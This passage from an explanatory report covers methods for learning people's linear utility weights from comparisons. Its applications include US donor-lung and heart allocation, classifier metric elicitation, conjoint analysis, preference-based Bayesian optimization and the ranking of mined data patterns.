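*Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility* uses this approach for utilities that depend on a single variable. The learner asks people to compare gambles whose outcomes all lie at the breakpoints, where the approximation is exact and so cannot cause a wrong cut. Adding breakpoints makes the curve between them more accurate but increases the number of unknowns.

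The learner can handle some other departures from a linear weighting by adding objectives. If the number of a patient's dependents matters more when the patient is young, it can add the product of the two scores. For the driver who insists on a minimum level of safety, it can add a score of 1 for routes that meet the minimum and 0 for the rest, if it knows the minimum.

More flexible models have more weights to learn. Dividing each of six objectives into four pieces gives 24 weights instead of 6. If answers are exact and the learner can construct every pair it needs, keeping the weight error to at most 0.01 then takes 253 bisection questions instead of 45. When people err at random, the minimum number of answers grows with the square of the number of weights, so four times as many weights require about 16 times as many answers. Adding a product for every pair of six objectives gives 21 weights,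 some of which may be negative, so methods that rely on non-negative weights no longer apply.

Few people will answer that many questions. With about 40 answers, a linear model that is slightly wrong may predict better than a flexible model with badly estimated weights. The kidney study is weak evidence for this. When Boerstler and colleagues fitted random forests, a flexible nonlinear method, to the same person's answers from different sessions, the models' predictions matched on 79.6% of pairs, compared with 82.7% for the logistic models.

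### Assuming only that more is better

At the other extreme, the learner could assume only that a higher score never makes an option worse. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, finding the option with the highest total utility for two people can take exponentially many bits of communication.

The proof uses options that have the same positive score on half of the objectives and zero on the others. There are 20 such options with 6 objectives, and 184,756 with 20 objectives. Each person has a private list of some of these options. An option is worth 1 to that person if it scores at least as high on every objective as some option on the list, and 0 otherwise. Raising an option's scores never lowers its utility, so these utilities are allowed.

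The learner must choose an option of length 1, and the listed options are also scaled to length 1. Any option that matched a listed one on every objective and exceeded it on at least one would be longer than 1. So only the listed options give any utility, and the total utility reaches 2 only for an option on both lists.

Finding the best option therefore reveals whether the two lists overlap, which is a standard problem in communication complexity called set disjointness. Even if the answer only has to be right two thirds of the time, solving it takes a number of bits proportional to the number of items that could be on the lists, which grows almost as fast as 2ᵏ. Since each comparison carries so few bits, the number of comparisons needed also grows exponentially.

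The exponential bound depends on there being two people. If a learner may show options of any length, it can find one person's best option by starting with one that scores high on every objective. It then lowers one objective at a time to zero and restores the score whenever the person prefers the earlier version. After k questions, the objectives that still have high scores correspond to an option on the list. Learning one person's entire list is much harder because each item may or may not be on it. With 20 objectives, this takes more than 116,000 comparisons.

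For the heart study's six objectives, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 13 comparisons, fewer than most participants answered. The all-or-nothing utilities in the proof are also far more irregular than a preference with a few bends or cut-offs. The bound is a good reason to assume some structure when there are many objectives, but that structure doesn't have to be linear.

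## Where is this used outside reinforcement learning?

Many organisations make decisions with a weighted sum of objectives, whether or not people really weigh them in fixed proportions. Some get the weights by asking people to make comparisons, though not always between options.

### Donor lungs

In the United States, a weighted sum determines which patient gets the first offer of a donor lung. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the country's allocation rules, introduced the weighted sum in March 2023. The earlier rules sorted candidates into 36 classes by age, blood type and distance. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) explains that under those rules, a very urgent patient 251 nautical miles from the donor could not rank above a less urgent one 249 nautical miles away.

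To find weights, OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. Participants compare the objectives themselves, two at a time, saying which matters more and rating the difference from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Comparing every pair of k objectives takes k(k − 1)/2 questions.

Suppose a driver says that time is twice as important as safety, safety is twice as important as scenery, and time is four times as important as scenery. The weights are then 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Real answers seldom multiply so neatly. Belmecheri, Aribi and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting the Learning for Ranking Patterns*, describe the usual remedy, which is to put the ratios in a k × k matrix A and solve

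Aw = λw,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue. If the ratios are consistent, λ equals k. If they are not, (λ − k)/(k − 1) measures the inconsistency. A driver who gives the first two answers but then says that scenery is twice as important as time has gone in a circle. The weights come out equal, λ is 3.5 and the measure is 0.25. That is about 43% of the average for random answers, and the usual limit is 10%.

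*Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn, 2020) reports that the lung exercise had six objectives and 196 participants, of whom 44% were transplant hospital professionals and 31% were patients. Most finished in one sitting, which took eight minutes on average. The table compares their weights, in percent, with those that fit the old rules for adult donors and with the two sets that OPTN has since adopted. In the participants' column, six groups, such as patients and hospital professionals, have equal influence.

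| Objective | Old rules | Participants | From 2023 | From 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency on the waiting list | 7 | 18 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Survival after transplant | 3 | 19 | 25 | 23.6 |
| Age (old rules favoured adults, later ones children) | 4 | 22 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Biology that makes matching hard | 5 | 18 | 15 | 14.2 |
| Having donated an organ | none | 11 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Closeness to the donor | 81 | 10 | 10 | 15 |

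The exercise was one of several inputs to the weights. In its minutes, the committee wrote only that the results "can help inform" them (OPTN, 2020). The committee also analysed the old rules, simulated ten sets of weights, and used an optimisation study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It finally proposed one of the simulated sets. The participants' influence is still visible in the new score, which counts urgency and survival after transplant equally, whereas the old rules counted urgency twice as heavily.

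The 81% weight for closeness shows how much a weight depends on the range of scores, since it comes from comparing a hospital next to the donor with one 4,415 nautical miles away. Alcorn notes that over more realistic distances the weight would be far lower, though still the largest. The participants' weights have a similar weakness, because participants judged in general terms whether closeness mattered more than survival, without a stated number of miles or days. People adjust too little for the range when they rate importance directly.

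The 2026 change shows the same problem in practice. After 2023, organs increasingly went to patients outside the official order. To make allocation simpler, the board voted in November 2025 to raise the weight on closeness from 10% to 15%, according to OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025). It also replaced the formulas that convert miles into a score, which had a much larger effect that the published weights don't show. A candidate 1,000 nautical miles from the donor used to get 1.25 points fewer than one at 400 miles, and now gets 9 fewer. Survival after transplant earns points in proportion to the expected days of life over five years, so the extra 600 miles used to offset about 92 days of expected survival and now offset about 696.

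A patient expected to live for half of the next year without a transplant gets only a sixth of the available urgency points, and the points rise steeply for patients closer to death. Transforming an objective in this way lets a weighted sum represent a nonlinear preference.

Early analyses found more transplants and fewer waiting-list deaths under the 2023 score, according to the review *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026). These analyses evaluate the change of system as a whole, so they cannot show whether different weights would have worked better.

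### Comparing patients or comparing systems

Zilberstein and colleagues argue that exercises like OPTN's confuse means with ends, because participants judge what should move a patient up the queue, while people care about what the system achieves. The lung optimisation study supports this argument. Raising the weight on children beyond 30% brought them no further gain, but a participant who wants more children to get transplants has no way of knowing that.

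In other studies, people choose between two patients. In 2020, Freedman and colleagues used such choices to adapt a kidney exchange, a scheme that matches patients with other patients' willing donors. They broke ties between equally large sets of transplants using weights estimated from these choices.

Comparing systems has a weakness too, since it can miss some claims that concern individuals. Whether someone who once donated an organ deserves priority depends partly on what others owe that person, and the answer barely affects any average.

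In the heart study, participants compared the results of whole policies, and their weights predicted 80% of their later stated preferences. Zilberstein and colleagues then averaged the 26 participants' weights so that the policy would maximise the participants' average utility. If each participant's estimated weights are within ε of their true weights, the average estimate is also within ε of the true average.

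Averaging people's weights requires a common scale, and the choice of scale affects who has more influence. If each person's weights add up to 1, everyone has the same total. If each person's weight vector has length 1 instead, someone who cares equally about all six objectives has a total of about 2.4, and someone who cares about only one has a total of 1. The average also doesn't show how much people disagree. The weight on hard-to-match patients averaged 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.16, so a few people must have given it much more weight than the rest did.

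### A heart policy built from the weights

The researchers then looked for a policy that does well under these weights, using a simulator that replays historical records of donors arriving, patients joining and leaving the waiting list, and patients' conditions changing. The simulator covers only adults, and a heart can go only to a patient with a compatible blood type within 1,000 nautical miles.

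The researchers used an integer program (an exact optimisation method) to find the best allocation for January to March 2019, given full knowledge of which donors and patients would arrive. A real policy has to allocate each heart as it becomes available, without knowing who will arrive later, so they trained a neural network to imitate the hindsight choices. The network produces a correction for each patient, which the policy adds to the life years the patient is predicted to gain from a transplant. The patient with the highest total gets the heart.

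The policy was tested on data from April to December 2019, which the network had not been trained on. The test compared it with the current tiered rules and with a "greedy" policy that always picks the patient predicted to gain the most life years.

| Objective | Average weight | Current rules | Greedy | Optimised | Best with hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life years gained per heart | 0.37 | 4.53 | 10.21 | 10.10 | 10.06 |
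| One-year survival on the waiting list | 0.28 | 87.3% | 87.4% | 87.4% | 87.6% |
| Transplant within a year | 0.12 | 45.4% | 47.8% | 47.5% | 50.3% |
| Transplant rate in disadvantaged communities | 0.09 | 58.8% | 60.8% | 66.2% | 67.3% |
| Transplant rate for hard-to-match patients | 0.10 | 58.5% | 56.2% | 59.5% | 60.0% |
| Miles per heart | 0.04 | 610 | 745 | 731 | 322 |
| Utility | | 0.308 | 0.430 | 0.441 | 0.466 |
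| Share of the best utility | | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 1 |

The optimised policy beats the current rules on everything except distance, so only someone who cared a great deal about distance would prefer the current rules. But the greedy policy, which doesn't use the participants' weights, achieves 92% of the improvement. The weights mainly make the distribution fairer. Compared with the greedy policy, the optimised policy raises the transplant rate by 5.4 percentage points in disadvantaged communities and by 3.3 points for hard-to-match patients, but gains about a tenth of a life year less per heart.

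The researchers also had to estimate the gain in life years with survival models, because nobody can observe how long a patient would have lived with a heart that went to someone else. They used the models' predictions both to choose patients under the two new policies and to measure the policies' success, whereas the current rules do not use these predictions. The models were also fitted to records up to 2022, which include the test months. The figures of 0.95 and 0.66 are therefore good evidence that the method can optimise a stated goal in simulation, but weaker evidence of how many years of life it would save.

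A real system also depends on people following the order it produces, which was the problem with lungs after 2023.

### Choosing a public policy from a list

A government agency may be unable to optimise a new policy and have only a short list of candidates, each with simulated results. *Active Preference Elicitation via Adjustable Robust Optimization* (Vayanos et al., 2020) presents a method for this case. Like minimax regret, the method keeps every set of weights that fits the answers and guards against the worst of them. It also chooses questions to improve the final recommendation, so it does not ask about differences that cannot change the choice.

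They tested the method with simulated policymakers and real records from homelessness services, where the policies decide who gets scarce housing. In 2023, Johnston, Vossler and colleagues tried it on 193 online workers. The workers compared policies for rationing hospital care among COVID-19 patients, based on outcomes such as survival. The method did 21% better than random questions at recommending policies with high utility. This result is useful because most comparisons between ways of choosing questions use simulated people.

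### Choosing how to score a classifier

A hospital that uses a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) to screen for a disease has to decide how many false alarms are worth one more detected case. Metric elicitation learns this trade-off from an expert's comparisons of classifiers. Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues introduced the method in 2019 in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*. With two classes, the objectives are how often the classifier correctly flags sick people and how often it correctly clears healthy ones. The learned weighted sum of the two becomes the success measure for choosing or training a classifier. If flagging a sick person is worth four times as much as clearing a healthy one, the best classifier flags everyone whose probability of disease is above one fifth.

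No classifier gets everything right, so the learner cannot choose the two scores freely, but it can vary the probability threshold at which the classifier flags someone. This produces a curve of classifiers, from one that flags everyone to one that flags nobody, and each is the best for some weights. As with routes that have two objectives, the expert's utility rises along the curve up to the expert's favourite classifier and then falls.

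Suppose the curve is a quarter of a circle and the expert's weights, scaled to length 1, are 0.8 for flagging the sick and 0.6 for clearing the healthy. The learner picks five evenly spaced classifiers and asks the expert to compare each with the next.

| Sick people flagged | Healthy people cleared | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 |
| 92% | 38% | 0.97 |
| 71% | 71% | 0.99 |
| 38% | 92% | 0.86 |
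| 0% | 100% | 0.60 |

The third classifier beats both its neighbours, so the favourite lies between the second and the fourth. The learner then places five classifiers along that half of the curve and repeats. Each round takes four questions and halves the range, so 32 questions narrow the angle of the weights to less than 0.01 radians. The number of questions needed to narrow the angle to within ε grows only as log(1/ε).

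A learner that knows the measure is a weighted sum could halve the range with one question, by comparing two classifiers that would tie if the weights were at its midpoint. The method's extra questions let it also handle other measures, provided the expert's utility has a single peak along the curve. The F-measure, a common score that is a ratio of two weighted sums, is one such measure.

Searching for the peak is also inaccurate when the expert cannot recognise small differences, because the curve is flat there. A classifier *a* radians from the favourite is worse by only about *a*²/2, so an expert who cannot notice a difference of 0.005 cannot tell the favourite from classifiers up to 0.1 radians away. The 2019 guarantee therefore has a weight error of order √τ, where τ is the smallest difference the expert can notice. Comparing classifiers from opposite ends of the curve would reduce the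 error in this example to about 0.004 radians, because the utility gap between them changes in proportion to the angle.

Later in 2019, Hiranandani and other colleagues extended the method to more than two classes, where the number of questions grows roughly in proportion to the number of kinds of error. They added measures that penalise unequal error rates between groups of people in 2020 and quadratic measures in 2022. The early experiments used simulated experts, and the first version with an interface for real users came in 2022, so there is much less evidence about how well doctors or other experts can compare tables of error rates.

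### Designing products

Conjoint analysis has been used with real people for longer. The objectives are product features, including a low price, so the weights can be used to calculate how much each feature is worth in dollars. If a $10 discount adds 0.05 to a buyer's utility and a padded handle adds 0.10, the handle is worth $20 to that buyer. A firm can then estimate how many people would choose a product before the firm makes it.

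In 2003, Toubia, Simester, Hauser and Dahan published a field test in which 330 people compared pairs of laptop bags worth about $100. Respondents indicated how strongly they preferred one bag, which gives more information than a plain choice, and later chose a bag to keep. The test supported polyhedral question design, which picks questions that cut across the longest direction of the set of weights still possible. Later sales of the bags were also consistent with the predictions. Real choices and sales are stronger evidence than agreement with more survey answers, because people who exaggerate how much a feature matters can end up with a bag that suits them less.

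Marriott used conjoint analysis in the 1980s to design its Courtyard hotel chain, as Wind, Green and colleagues described in 1989. The chain grew from three test hotels in 1983 to 90 in 1987. This growth shows the design was commercially successful, but the study had no chain designed without conjoint analysis to compare it with.

### Guiding expensive experiments

In engineering, measuring the objectives often requires an expensive experiment. A car designer might want low weight, gentle deceleration in a crash and little intrusion into the cabin. Each test measures all three for one design, but only the designer can say which combination is best.

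*Preference Exploration for Efficient Bayesian Optimization with Multiple Outcomes* (Lin, Astudillo, Frazier and Bakshy, 2022) uses pairwise comparisons in Bayesian optimization. Its method alternates between running experiments and asking the designer to compare pairs of outcome vectors. One statistical model predicts the outcomes of untested designs, and another predicts the designer's utility for those outcomes. The method uses both models to suggest the next experiment.

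The learner asks about the pair whose better member has the highest expected utility. Suppose one outcome is certain to be worth 5, and another is equally likely to be worth 3 or 7. The better of the two is worth 6 on average, so the learner picks this pair over two outcomes that are both certain to be worth 5. This rule leads the learner to ask about outcomes that are promising and uncertain, and to ask few questions about outcomes that the designer would never accept.

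The utility in this method may be curved, so it does not produce one fixed set of weights. In 2025, Wang, Branke and Poloczek replaced the utility model with a group of neural networks whose output can only rise as an objective improves. In experiments with simulated decision-makers, their version found better designs than earlier methods, and removing the restriction made the results worse. Assuming that more is better is therefore useful in practice, although that assumption alone gives no good guarantee on the number of questions.

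### Ranking patterns found in data

A program that searches shop records for rules such as "people who buy bread also buy butter" can find millions of rules. Statisticians have many measures of how interesting a rule is, but these often give conflicting results. AHPRank, the method of Belmecheri and colleagues, uses seven of these measures as objectives and learns a weight for each from the rules that a user finds more interesting.

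The learner applies the analytic hierarchy process by having the user rank some rules rather than compare measures. It calculates how closely each measure agrees with that ranking. For each pair of measures, it treats the one that agrees more as more important and converts the difference in agreement to the scale from 1 to 9. When each question shows just two rules, agreement is the share of the user's choices that a measure predicts correctly.

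This is quick, but it does not estimate the weights as this report defines them. Suppose a user cares only about the first measure, and the second usually ranks rules the same way. Both measures agree well with the user's choices, so both get a large weight, no matter how many answers the user gives.

Belmecheri and colleagues tested AHPRank with simulated users on five datasets of 0.5 to 2.5 million rules. One user had random linear weights, another followed a strict order of measures, and the third ranked rules by a statistic that was not one of the seven measures. The baseline was RankingSVM, an established way to fit linear weights to rankings. On the smallest dataset, with a fifth of the rules used for training, RankingSVM was slightly more accurate for all three users but took about 15 minutes, compared with about 10 seconds for AHPRank. On the other four datasets, RankingSVM did not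 finish within an hour. This slowness matters less if the user answers only a few questions, but by the hundredth question the user could wait ten seconds.

When 40% of the answers to 20 questions were reversed, the average correlation between AHPRank's ranking and the user's fell from 0.77 to 0.70, while RankingSVM's fell from 0.71 to 0.54. The averaging probably makes AHPRank more robust, since random mistakes shrink the differences in agreement by about the same proportion for every measure.

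Combining the measures helped less than one might expect. The table shows the average correlation with the user's ranking over the five datasets.

| Simulated user | AHPRank | Best single measure for each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Random linear weights | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Strict order of measures | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Outside statistic | 0.79 | 0.81 |

The best measure is not known in advance, but a learner could pick the one that most closely matches the user's answers. The study did not test this simpler method.

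### How the uses differ

The methods that need the fewest questions assume that the learner can build any option. This is easiest when people compare hypothetical results, such as made-up transplant statistics or crash measurements, because nobody has to produce them. Product designers have almost as much freedom, but some features cannot be combined. Classifiers are limited to a curve of achievable results. Rules found in data and simulated public policies come as a fixed list.

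An option that scores zero on every objective, which Shao and colleagues need for diluting other options, is rarer. Buying nothing does not qualify, because a person who buys nothing pays nothing and so gets the best possible score on price. A classifier usually cannot score zero on both objectives either, because one that flags nobody misses every sick person but correctly clears every healthy one. Imaginary transplant results can be all zero on the learner's scale, but then the person has to judge a health system worse than any that exists.

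The uses differ most in who is harmed by a mistake. An analyst with badly ranked rules loses some time and can correct the ranking. A firm that misjudges its customers loses sales, but can see from the loss that something is wrong. In screening and transplantation, a mistake harms patients who may never have answered any of the comparison questions, and a patient's death on the waiting list does not show which weight was wrong.

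The public comments on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* come from people in that position. One transplant patient who had nearly died waiting wrote that the new weights would kill others like him. Two directors of a Florida transplant programme expected longer waits for older people with scarred lungs, who may depend on organs from far away. These were predictions, made when the change had been in force for less than three weeks. Several commenters objected that the board had acted before any public consultation and against the unanimous advice of its lung committee. The new weights will lapse after twelve months unless the board adopts them permanently.
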